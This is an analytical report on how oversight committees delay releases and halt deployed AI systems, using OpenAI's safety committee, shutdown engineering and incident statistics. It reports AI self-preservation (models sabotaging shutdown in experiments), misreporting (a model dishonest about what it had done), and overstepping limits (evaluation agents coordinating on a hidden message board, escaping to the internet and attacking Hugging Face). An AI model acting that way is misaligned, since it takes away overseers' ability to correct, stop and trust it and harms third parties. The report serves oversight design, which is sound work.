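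The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. OpenAI's managers may accept that the committee has the last word, or the committee may have asked only for short delays that they did not mind. Nobody outside the company can tell which without knowing how long the delays lasted and what they cost. Kolter was also describing his own committee's work. His account establishes that the SSC has used its power, but OpenAI has not yet publicly resisted the committee over a disagreement.

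### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The model was due in October and was better than earlier ones at finishing demanding tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of the Wall Street Journal's report.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the Journal did not name the two evaluations on which the model did worse.

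Jain said in the statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain also said that a model that stops to ask permission at every obstacle is safer but less useful, and that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness. The company has not published the standard it applied, so outsiders cannot check how far the model fell short. The problems Jain described also differ from the dangerous capabilities that the Preparedness Framework tracks. Under that framework, evidence that a model ignores its instructions matters mainly for judging whether the safeguards are good enough.

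The public record attributes the decision to OpenAI and does not identify the person or committee that made it. Jain explained the decision but is not named as having made it. In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont reported for the Associated Press that the company's researchers had voiced the concerns. CBS News, Reporter.gr and Beaumont do not mention the SSC. The committee may have reviewed the model or encouraged the decision, but no published evidence supports counting the decision as a third formal delay.

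Reports also disagree about whether OpenAI refused the release or postponed it. Beaumont calls it a delay, while Free Press Journal writes that OpenAI abandoned the release. Reporter.gr says the company would turn to making future models safer. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back models "when we need more time to meet our safety standards", which leaves open a later release. Either way, the episode is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned launch for safety reasons, though it shows little about the committee because leadership may not have needed persuading.

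### Voting rules

A committee that votes on releases has to choose how many votes it takes to block one. Suppose a committee has five members, and each independently votes to block an unsafe model with probability 0.8 and a safe one with probability 0.2.

| Votes needed to block | Share of unsafe models the committee blocks | Share of safe models the committee blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.97% | 67% |
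| Three of five | 94% | 6% |
| All five | 33% | 0.03% |

If any one member can block, an unsafe model gets through only when all five miss the danger, which happens about 0.03% of the time (0.2 to the fifth power). A safe model gets through only when all five correctly clear it, which happens 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). If blocking takes all five votes, the committee blocks an unsafe model 33% of the time and a safe one about 0.03% of the time. If blocking takes a majority, the chance of blocking an unsafe model is the sum of the chances of exactly three, four and five votes to block, which are 20%, 41% and 33%, or 94% in total.

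The choice of voting rule depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does, even though majority voting looks best in the table. If ten models in every hundred are unsafe, replacing majority voting with a veto for every member would stop about 0.6 more unsafe models per hundred, but it would also block about 55 more safe ones. The veto is worth using only if releasing an unsafe model does at least 96 times as much damage as blocking a safe one. That could easily be true of a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, but it is unlikely to be true of a tool that summarises meetings.

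Blocking a safe model also does less harm if the block lasts two weeks than if it is permanent. A committee could therefore let any one member demand further tests but require a majority to refuse a release outright.

The figures are too optimistic because committee members share information. At OpenAI, for example, the members of the SAG read the same Capabilities Report. Suppose the staff's tests miss the danger in one unsafe model out of ten, so nobody votes to block it. For the other nine, each member votes to block with probability 8/9. Each member still votes to block 80% of unsafe models. But giving every member a veto now stops 90% of unsafe models instead of 99.97%, and requiring a majority stops 89%. Adding members cannot raise either figure above 90%, because they would read the same report.

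In the extreme case, all five members always vote the same way. The committee then blocks 80% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones under every voting rule, so it is no more accurate than one person. Discussion can have a similar effect if members defer to the chair or to the only expert. Writing down their votes before the discussion would reduce that problem but wouldn't correct a misleading report.

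Evidence from a separate source helps more. The SAG can ask independent experts to comment on the material staff give it. According to ITPro, Transluce, one of OpenAI's new outside evaluators, will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If Transluce finds a danger that staff missed and the committee hears about it, the members' errors will no longer all come from the same source.

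A committee should also be wary of voting again on an unchanged proposal. An unsafe model has a 6% chance of passing a single majority vote, and would have a 26% chance of passing at least one of five if the votes were independent. Real members would remember their earlier votes, but staff can produce the same effect by rerunning an unreliable safety test until the model passes. The committee can prevent this by requiring a changed model or new evidence before a second vote, as long as it sees all the earlier results.

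### What a delay is worth

A committee that suspects a problem has to decide how long to continue its review. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $500 million of harm, and further review would avert that harm 60% of the time. Review would then reduce the expected harm of $10 million by $6 million. If each week of delay costs $1.5 million, the committee can justify up to four weeks.

This calculation treats the review as a single block, although reviewers usually find more in the first weeks than in later ones. Suppose two weeks of review would prevent the harm 40% of the time, and two more weeks would raise that to 60%. The first two weeks cost $3 million and save $4 million on average. The next two also cost $3 million but save only $2 million. The committee should stop reviewing after two weeks, even though a four-week delay would break even.

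The 2% is also a guess, and the review's value is proportional to it, so the review is worth $3 million at 1% and $12 million at 4%. This uncertainty is worse for rare disasters. A 1 in 10,000 chance of $200 billion in damage would justify spending $12 million on the same review, but nobody has seen enough such disasters to know whether the true chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The $500 million harm in the example is much smaller and falls below the dollar thresholds in both of OpenAI's frameworks.

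An average also doesn't show how bad the worst outcome would be. A company can recover from a certain loss of $6 million, but perhaps not from a loss of $500 million, and compensation can't undo a death. A committee may reasonably accept a longer delay than the calculation supports when the harm would be irreversible. It should also check that the review can avert the harm, because finding a flaw achieves little if nobody knows how to fix it and the model is released anyway.

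The calculation also leaves out who bears the losses from a delay. The SSC's mission-only duty bars its members from counting the sales OpenAI Group would lose, but they could still count what the public would lose. If a model finds security flaws, for example, hospitals and power companies might have used it to repair their own systems, and a long delay could leave them exposed to attackers who already have a similar tool.

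## Halting a system that is already running

Once an AI system is in use, people arrange their work around it. A committee that halts the system has to consider what those people will do without it, as well as what the system was doing wrong.

A halt takes five steps. Someone recognises a trigger, a person with authority orders the stop, that person decides how much of the system to stop, staff bring the system to a safe state, and someone checks that the activity has ended everywhere.

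### Recognising the trigger and giving the order

One night in 2014, alarms in the control room of DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, showed high pressure in the equipment. The cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, but the operators blamed a familiar problem with liquid collecting in the vent pipes. The chemical's release killed four workers. Perez uses the accident to show that being able to stop a system is useless until someone interprets the warning correctly.

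If each of an AI agent's steps looks reasonable, none may set off an alarm, but a monitoring program can look for a pattern across them. Perez cites a 2026 test by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That warning helps only if a person or program can act before the agent completes those steps.

A committee that meets once a month cannot halt a system at once, so it needs an emergency delegate, a named person who may do so subject to later review by the committee. In a hospital, this could be the senior doctor on duty. The delegate also needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and the passwords or controls to halt the system.

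Some organisations let many more people call a stop. Under the London Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, engine drivers, guards and gatekeepers all carried detonators, small explosive charges that they could clip to the rail to warn an approaching train. A driver who ran over one had to stop. The railway gave this power to the staff likely to be near an obstruction. An organisation using AI could similarly let any employee pause a system briefly, then let the delegate decide whether to extend the pause.

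### Deciding how much to stop

A halt can cover one function, one client or the whole system. Suppose a company's AI customer-service agent starts refunding people who are owed nothing. The company can stop the refunds by cutting off the agent's access to payments, and the agent can still answer questions. If the fault affects only one business client's account, the company can suspend the agent for that client. If nobody knows the cause, it is safer to halt the whole agent until someone finds it.

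The company has these choices only if it can stop the system in parts. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

OpenAI's halt that August was narrower. The company could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, so it paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security controls but continued development.

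Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard requires developers to describe how they would return to an earlier version, how they would turn features off, and how long each change would take to reach every place the system runs. Perez points out that these duties depend on an existing ability to stop the system, which the standard does not require anyone to build.

### Reaching a safe state

A safe state is one in which a stopped system causes no further harm, including harm from the stop itself. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems in a safe state, but it does not define the term.

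The order of a shutdown matters in chemical plants. A refinery, for example, holds material under pressure, at high temperature or in the middle of a reaction, and cutting the power abruptly can cause an explosion or a toxic release. Trained operators therefore shut it down in a set sequence. Even when an American court orders work at a dangerous workplace to stop, federal law allows for stopping "in a safe and orderly manner".

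A system can also become dangerous after it has stopped, if it has to be running to stay safe. On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut the engine down, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment and the fire that followed killed 47 people.

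Halting an AI agent partway through a task can cause a similar problem. For example, a scheduling agent might cancel a patient's old appointment and be halted before it books the new one. Staff need a list of open tasks so they can finish, cancel or take over each one. They should also save the agent's records before shutting it down, because cutting the power may corrupt the logs needed to find out what went wrong.

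Halting a system can do more harm than the fault when other people depend on it. Suppose a hospital takes 200 X-rays a day. Its software clears 60 of them as normal, which leaves 140 for doctors, who can read 150. The software then starts wrongly clearing about one urgent case a day. If the hospital switches it off, 50 X-rays go unread each day. If 4% of all X-rays are urgent, the halt delays two urgent cases a day to avoid missing one.

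A narrower halt works better. The hospital could stop the software from clearing X-rays but keep using its ratings to decide which ones doctors read first. The 50 X-rays left unread each day would then be ones the software had rated normal. About one of them would be urgent, and a doctor would eventually read it. The backlog would still grow, so the hospital would need extra doctors within days, and it can arrange for them before anything goes wrong.

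People who depend on a system also need to know that it has stopped. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told them so and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people, some of them children, climbed out onto the track. When medical software is halted, its users may not notice, and a nurse who sees no warnings on a screen may conclude that no patient is in danger.

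### Checking that the activity has ended

An agent's report that it has stopped is weak evidence that it has. Perez describes experiments in which Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen AI models. Some models sabotaged their shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs, even with explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Putting the instruction in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that rank above a user's messages, made most models more likely to resist.

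These were artificial situations, and the models often suspect that they are being tested. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, Chen and colleagues found that models resisted shutdown at a rate of about 16%, among the lowest for any misbehaviour they measured. Even so, a committee that can cancel a password or close an account shouldn't rely on instructing the model to stop.

Staff can then check records that the agent cannot alter. For the scheduling agent, these could include the cloud provider's list of running programs and the appointment system's log of recent changes. If bookings are still changing an hour after the halt, another copy of the agent may be running, or instructions it sent earlier may still be taking effect.

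The committee also needs a rule for what staff should assume when they get no answer. On the Metropolitan Railway, a driver who heard a detonator and then saw no further signal had to treat this as a danger signal. Similarly, if a cloud provider has not confirmed that a server is off, staff should assume that the agent on it is still running.

### A sepsis alert at Michigan Medicine

A committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, went through several of these steps in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. The hospital used a model from the software company Epic Systems that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It deactivated the model in April 2020.

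Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues (2021) describe the decision in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. The pandemic had changed who was in the hospital and why they had fevers. The model was trained on earlier patients, for whom a fever was a better sign of bacterial sepsis, and it began producing spurious alerts. This is called dataset shift, where the data a model receives no longer resemble its training data. The hospital's clinical AI committee, chaired by one of the article's authors, took the model out of use.

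The trigger was a change in the patients, not a fault in the software or a change to it. A committee that reviewed the model only when Epic released a new version would have had no reason to look at it that April.

The model had weaknesses before the pandemic too. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on Michigan Medicine's records from December 2018 to October 2019. At the alert threshold they studied, it flagged 18% of hospital stays but missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Staff complain when false alarms interrupt them, but missed cases produce no alert, so a hospital can find them only by comparing the model's warnings with what later happened to its patients.

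Newer guidance would help a hospital in this position. If it had the clinical owner and performance measures from the cardiovascular framework, it would know who should notice a large number of false sepsis alerts. If it also had the rollback plan from the gynecology review, it would know how its wards would watch for sepsis while the model was off.

Hospitals run by the US government have a stricter obligation. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, presumes that AI is "high-impact" when federal agencies use it as a principal basis for diagnosing patients, assessing their risks or treating them. Agencies must monitor such systems for changes in "the context of use or associated data", which would include a change like the one in Michigan. The memorandum would not have applied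 to Michigan Medicine, which belongs to a state university.

### Discretionary and automatic halts

The Michigan committee's halt was discretionary: people weighed the evidence and decided to stop. An automatic halt happens when a preset condition is met. Discretion suits problems that nobody foresaw, such as a pandemic, but people may hesitate even when the rules are clear. For example, pilots must break off a landing and go around when their approach to the runway is unstable. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report that found they do so only about 3% of the time. The aviation industry responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

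Chemical plants go further, using sensors that close valves when a measurement crosses a limit. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state. OpenAI's Control Room follows a similar principle by withholding models' output when the Control Room itself fails. Some researchers propose building this principle into computer chips, which would stop running AI models unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renewed their authorisation.

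Automatic halts can fail too. They will stop healthy systems if their limits are set too low and miss real faults if the limits are too high. The mechanism may also be open to attack. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and they discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

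An organisation can let a program stop the system and a person decide what happens next. The PAUSE Act, a California bill that did not become law, would have required this for companion chatbots. If a user credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying to that user until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation.

### The federal duty to discontinue

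The memorandum that covers federal hospitals, M-25-21, contains an automatic rule for the whole executive branch, except intelligence agencies and national security systems. Agencies must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use of AI that does not comply with a set of minimum practices. The duty applies only to the AI function, so an agency could switch off an AI risk score and keep the patient records that contain it.

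A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. For each one, an agency must:

- test the system before use;
- assess its likely effects, with a review by someone in the agency who did not develop it;
- monitor it in operation;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
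- offer timely human review and appeals, where appropriate;
- take account of feedback from users and the public.

An agency must halt a system if it has not carried out a required practice, whether or not anyone has proved that the AI caused harm. For example, an agency that has never tested its model for detecting fraudulent benefit claims must stop using it, even if every accusation so far has been correct. Officials don't have to argue about how much harm justifies a halt, but the rule can also end a useful service over a gap that staff could have closed in a week.

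An agency can avoid the duty in three ways. It can determine in writing that a use is not high-impact after all. It can run the system as a pilot of limited scale and duration, which its chief AI officer must certify. Or the officer can waive one or more of the practices.

To grant a waiver, the officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of the particular system, that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground allows for the harm a halt can do. The second could cover many systems, because an agency that depends on one can describe almost any interruption as unacceptable.

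Under the OMB memorandum, the chief AI officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year and may revoke one at any time. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, with the evidence for it. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver, or state that it has no active waivers, so the public can see which safeguards a system is running without. The memorandum's 2024 predecessor also had a waiver process, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation.

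The same officer is responsible for promoting AI in the agency, which creates a conflict of interest. Large agencies must also have an AI governance board, with a deputy secretary or equivalent as chair and the chief AI officer as vice-chair. The memorandum does not give this board a vote on waivers.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the practices, and the memorandum was still in force that May. The policy makes the halt automatic, but no program switches off a system when a practice lapses. An official has to notice the lapse, admit it and stop the system. OMB can ask for the documentation, but the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a non-compliant system could not use it to demand a halt.

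### How often people stop harmful AI systems

Perez looked for evidence of halts in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses involving AI. He started with the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026 and set aside 80 to develop his method. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified each of the remaining 1,400 using the database's summary and up to eight reports. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

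In 972 of these, or 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. For example, a security robot hit a small child in a California shopping mall in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counts this as no stop.

Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by private organisations, such as Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch in 2016. Government agencies made 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. The other 32 were technical cut-offs inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch. A halt by a company's oversight committee would normally count as a private decision, and those decisions ended about 6% of all the incidents.

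The models also classified incidents by whether a stop would have been possible, and they labeled none as impossible to stop in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not. Perez divides the other 632 into cases where nobody had the legal authority to require a stop and cases where the technology for stopping did not exist.

| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share missing authority |
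|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, is one of the cases where nobody had the authority to halt the system. Critics documented its errors and racial disparities for years, but no institution was responsible for suspending it. In 51 cases of physical harm, the technical means to halt the system were missing. Of these, 15 involved vehicles, 9 involved robots, and 18 involved chatbots, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. The technical means were also missing in 30 of the 35 cases involving agents.

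The overall result, that authority was missing in 506 of 632 cases, depends heavily on one rule. Perez told the models to classify deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as lacking legal authority, because he considers the main gap to be the absence of a duty to remove them. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Counting those cases as technical gaps instead would lower the share missing authority from 80% to 41%. In his own test, Perez reclassified only the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement, and the share fell to 68%. The rule has less effect on the finding about physical harms, because few of them involve such content.

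The two models agreed on what had stopped the system, if anything, in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Adjusted for chance agreement, the scores were 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or serious, and changed the classification of five. The finding that 80% of incidents had no stop is more reliable, since the share was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically.

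Stops were more common for more autonomous systems. People or safeguards stopped 18% of systems that only produced an output, 23% of those that assisted a human decision and 32% of agents. Perez cannot tell whether agents were stopped more often because institutions are warier of them or because they are more dangerous. Only 120 incidents involved agents, and the models' autonomy classifications were among their least reliable.

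The database may make halts look rarer than they are. It depends on public reports, which over-represent visible harms such as deepfakes, and half its incidents date from 2024 or later. If a hospital committee switches off a faulty model before it hurts anyone, newspapers may have nothing to report. The 80% therefore describes publicised failures, not the chance that a committee will fail to stop a harmful system. To estimate that chance, researchers would need committees' own records, including halts that prevented harm and warnings that nobody acted on.

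## How fast a committee must act

A committee with binding power to halt a system and a reliable way to switch it off can still act too late. Suppose a phone company uses an AI agent to manage customers' accounts, and a fault makes the agent cut off, every hour, 600 customers who have paid their bills. Five delays separate the start of the fault from its end.

| Delay | What ends it | Hours | Customers wrongly cut off |
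|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the problem | 2 | 1,200 |
| Escalation | The report reaches someone who can call the committee | 1 | 600 |
| Convening | Enough members meet | 24 | 14,400 |
| Deciding | The committee orders a halt | 3 | 1,800 |
| Executing | The agent stops cutting people off | 0.5 | 300 |

The harm done before the stop is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the total delay. Here that is 600 × 30.5, or 18,300 customers. An off switch that worked instantly would spare only 300 of them, because most of the harm happens while the company waits for the committee to meet.

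If an emergency delegate can order the halt after half an hour's thought, the company doesn't have to wait for the committee to convene and decide. The total delay falls to 4 hours, and the number of customers falls to 2,400.

The calculation assumes that the agent cuts off customers at a steady rate. If the fault spreads and the rate doubles every ten hours, the agent cuts off about 63,000 customers before the committee's halt takes effect and about 2,800 before the delegate's halt does.

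It also assumes that whoever sees the evidence orders a halt. If they let the system continue, the harm goes on until something makes them look again, as happened at OpenAI in 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the main dates, with times in UTC.

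| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Continued training and testing |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the evaluation | On-call staff advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity crashed an internal server | Took the server offline the next day and rebuilt it |
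| 7 July | The rebuilt server was in use | Resumed the evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19 July | A new security alert came at 12:03 | Began stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Evidence from both companies matched | Linked its agents to the attack and blocked the evaluation entirely |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, checked part of this timeline for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They also date the start of the attack to 11 July, but they give the launch of the test runs as 7 July in one passage and 8 July in another. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the dates of the crash, the advice and the attribution rest on the company's own account.

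OpenAI had noticed warning signs well before the attack. In late May, the team saw the message board about two weeks after its first message, and the responders on 27 June also recognised it. Yet the leaders who handled the crash on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They dealt with a compromised server, and the evaluations restarted two days later. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon.

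Stopping the run on 27 June would have prevented the attack only if OpenAI had also kept the evaluations off until it understood what the agents had been doing. The agents responsible for the attack came from runs the company launched after the restart. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

After the restart, detection failed as well. OpenAI had programs to monitor models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after the incident, when it knew what the behaviour looked like.

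Metz and Stone reported for Bloomberg, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, that the agents did much of the work of the attack within 13 hours. A committee that learned of the attack at the start but took 24 hours to convene would have met too late to stop that work.

Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident about inadequate monitoring of models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to keep releases on time. The employees, who were anonymous, said OpenAI added no security measures. If their account is right, the warning reached the executives, who made the wrong decision. The employees warned about monitoring in general and did not predict this attack.

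On 19 July OpenAI began halting the tests five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The company had not yet linked the agents to the harm at Hugging Face, but it could halt the tests without knowing about that.

Completing the halt took another ten days. OpenAI believed it had shut down all work using the main model and closely related models by 23 July, then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

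### The SSC's part

No published evidence shows that the SSC took part in any of these decisions before the attack. On-call staff gave the advice on 27 June, and OpenAI has not said who approved the restart on 7 July. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures to contain the agents.

The committee's known role came after the incident. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The technical report says the investigation and repairs went through OpenAI's safety governance processes. It describes the general duties of the SAG and SSC but does not identify any measure that either group required or rejected.

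A committee of part-time directors could hardly have responded to the alerts itself. The alert of 27 June, the crash of 4 July, the start of the attack on 11 July and the alert of 19 July all fell on weekends. The SSC could have set rules in advance, such as which incidents staff had to report to it and who had to approve a restart. OpenAI's plans after the incident include clarifying who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve their return to use.

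### Faster stops at OpenAI

OpenAI has since changed the default for its most severe alerts. Previously, agents kept running when responders were unsure whether an alert was real. Now responders have 30 minutes after OpenAI pages them to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI announced this rule for alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors, but the alert on 19 July came from a separate security tool. Had the rule covered that alert, and had OpenAI paged someone as soon as it came, the rule would have required a pause by about 12:33, five hours before the stops began. The rule also depends on how staff rank an alert. On 27 June they knew the activity was real but judged that it did not justify stopping.

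Control Room, the system OpenAI introduced in November, shortens the last of the five delays. Raj reports that it blocks further output from a model within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction to stop. The phone company's agent would cut off about six more customers in that time. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds start only after a person or a monitoring program decides to intervene.

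A monitoring program can shorten the earlier delays too. In OpenAI's Control Room system, the monitor is another AI model that can order a stop itself. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI credits such a monitor with catching a model that contacted an outside chatbot during training in September. The company then paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. Catching a problem with a monitor is better than learning of an intrusion from the victim, although the evidence that the monitor worked comes from OpenAI.

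### How often to look at the evidence

If the phone company checks its agent once a day and a fault begins at a random time, the fault runs for an average of 12 hours before the next check, and the agent cuts off 7,200 customers in that time. Hourly checks reduce the averages to half an hour and 300 customers. But every extra check is another chance to mistake a random fluctuation for a fault.

Medical researchers face the same problem. A data monitoring committee of independent experts, usually doctors and statisticians, examines a clinical trial's results while the trial is running and recommends whether to continue. If the drug has no effect and the committee tests the results once, at the conventional 5% significance level, it has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the drug has one. If it repeats the test each time results come in from another fifth of the patients, and stops at the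 first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%.

Five tests on separate groups of patients would give a 23% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵). The committee's figure is lower because each look includes all the patients from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree.

An O'Brien-Fleming boundary, proposed in 1979, keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% by requiring much stronger evidence early in the trial than later. With five equally spaced looks, the committee stops the trial at look *k* only if the difference between the two groups of patients exceeds 2.04 × √(5/*k*) standard errors. A standard error measures how much that difference typically varies by chance.

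| Look | Difference needed, in standard errors | Chance of a difference this large at that look if the drug has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.04 | 4.1% |

At the first look, a useless drug would cross the boundary about once in 200,000 trials. At the last look, the test is almost as easy to pass as the ordinary 5% test, so the committee loses little by looking early.

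A hospital could use this method for a ten-week trial of new software, with a review every two weeks. The method suits permanent use less well, because the trial's boundary depends on a planned number of reviews. If staff test each day's new data at the 5% level, they have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, and over a long enough period a false alarm becomes almost certain. They could instead decide how many false alarms a month they can tolerate and set the threshold to match.

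The boundary is also strictest at the start, which can be the wrong time for an AI system. Researchers have good reason not to end a trial early because of a lucky first month. But a company that has just released an agent knows little about how it will behave, and may want to stop it on weaker evidence than it would need a year later. Trial committees often accept weaker evidence to stop a drug that seems harmful than to stop one that seems to work.

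Another difficulty is that AI agents can influence one another. In most drug trials, one patient's reaction does not cause another's, so statisticians can treat each patient as separate evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents shared a message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. A statistical test that treated those agents as independent would greatly misjudge how likely they were to fail together.

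Most trials also have a comparison group. Without one, a hospital may not know whether its software has deteriorated or its patients have changed, as they did at Michigan Medicine during the pandemic.

Some decisions don't need repeated testing. A single confirmed break-in at another company can justify a halt. On 27 June OpenAI's responders had already traced the activity to agents in the evaluation, so they had to judge how serious it was, not whether it was a random fluctuation.

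### Quorum and emergency delegates

A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part for a committee's decision to count. It prevents one or two people from acting in the committee's name, but the committee may act too late if it can't gather enough members quickly.

Suppose a committee has five members, and on a weekend night each has a 60% chance of answering within an hour. With a quorum of three, the committee can act within the hour 68% of the time. Reducing the quorum to two raises this to 91%. If the organisation instead puts a delegate and a deputy on call, and each answers 90% of the time, at least one will answer 99% of the time. These figures assume that people miss calls for unrelated reasons, but a public holiday or a network failure could make several of them unreachable at once.

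The committee can set different quorums for different decisions. For example, two members might be enough to confirm a delegate's halt, while restarting the system could require a majority.

A delegate needs written instructions that cover which triggers permit a halt, which ones require it, how much of the system the delegate may stop, and how soon the delegate must tell the committee. Without them, the delegate has to work out the limits of their authority while the harm continues.

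The delegate also needs protection. If managers punish needless halts but never late ones, a sensible delegate will wait for more evidence. The committee can correct this by judging a halt on what the delegate knew at the time, even if the alert later proves false.

OpenAI's responders are in effect emergency delegates for the most severe alerts. In its announcement, OpenAI does not say who can approve restarting a run the responders have stopped.

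### Emergency halts that expire

Most committees would not want to give one delegate the power to stop a system indefinitely. Automatic expiry limits that power by ending the halt at a fixed time unless the committee confirms it, and it also forces the committee to meet. American federal courts have a similar rule. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a temporary restraining order issued without notice to the other side lasts at most 14 days, unless the court extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension.

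An emergency halt has to last longer than the committee needs to convene and decide. In the phone company's case, the delegate's halt takes effect four hours after the fault begins. The committee takes 24 hours to convene and three to decide, and reaches its decision at hour 30. If the halt expires after 24 hours, the agent restarts at hour 28. Even if the committee then orders a new halt, staff need half an hour to carry it out, and the agent cuts off another 1,500 customers before it takes effect. A 72-hour limit would avoid this and usually cover a weekend.

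Letting a halt expire is dangerous if the system then restarts by default and can cause severe harm. The committee might fail to meet, or managers who want the system back might delay the meeting. Alternatively, the delegate's authority could expire while the system stays off, and the decision would pass automatically to the full board. That protects the public better, but the board's members may know little about the problem.

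The organisation should also prevent delegates from renewing their own halts on the same evidence. Otherwise delegates could keep a system off for months through repeated 72-hour halts, without the committee ever deciding whether it should stay off.

### The case against haste

Stopping quickly also has costs. Suppose each wrongful disconnection costs a customer $10, so the phone company's agent does $6,000 of harm an hour if it is faulty. The agent's useful work is worth $2,000 an hour, which the company loses during a halt whether or not the fault is real. The delegate should halt the agent only if the chance of a real fault is greater than one in three.

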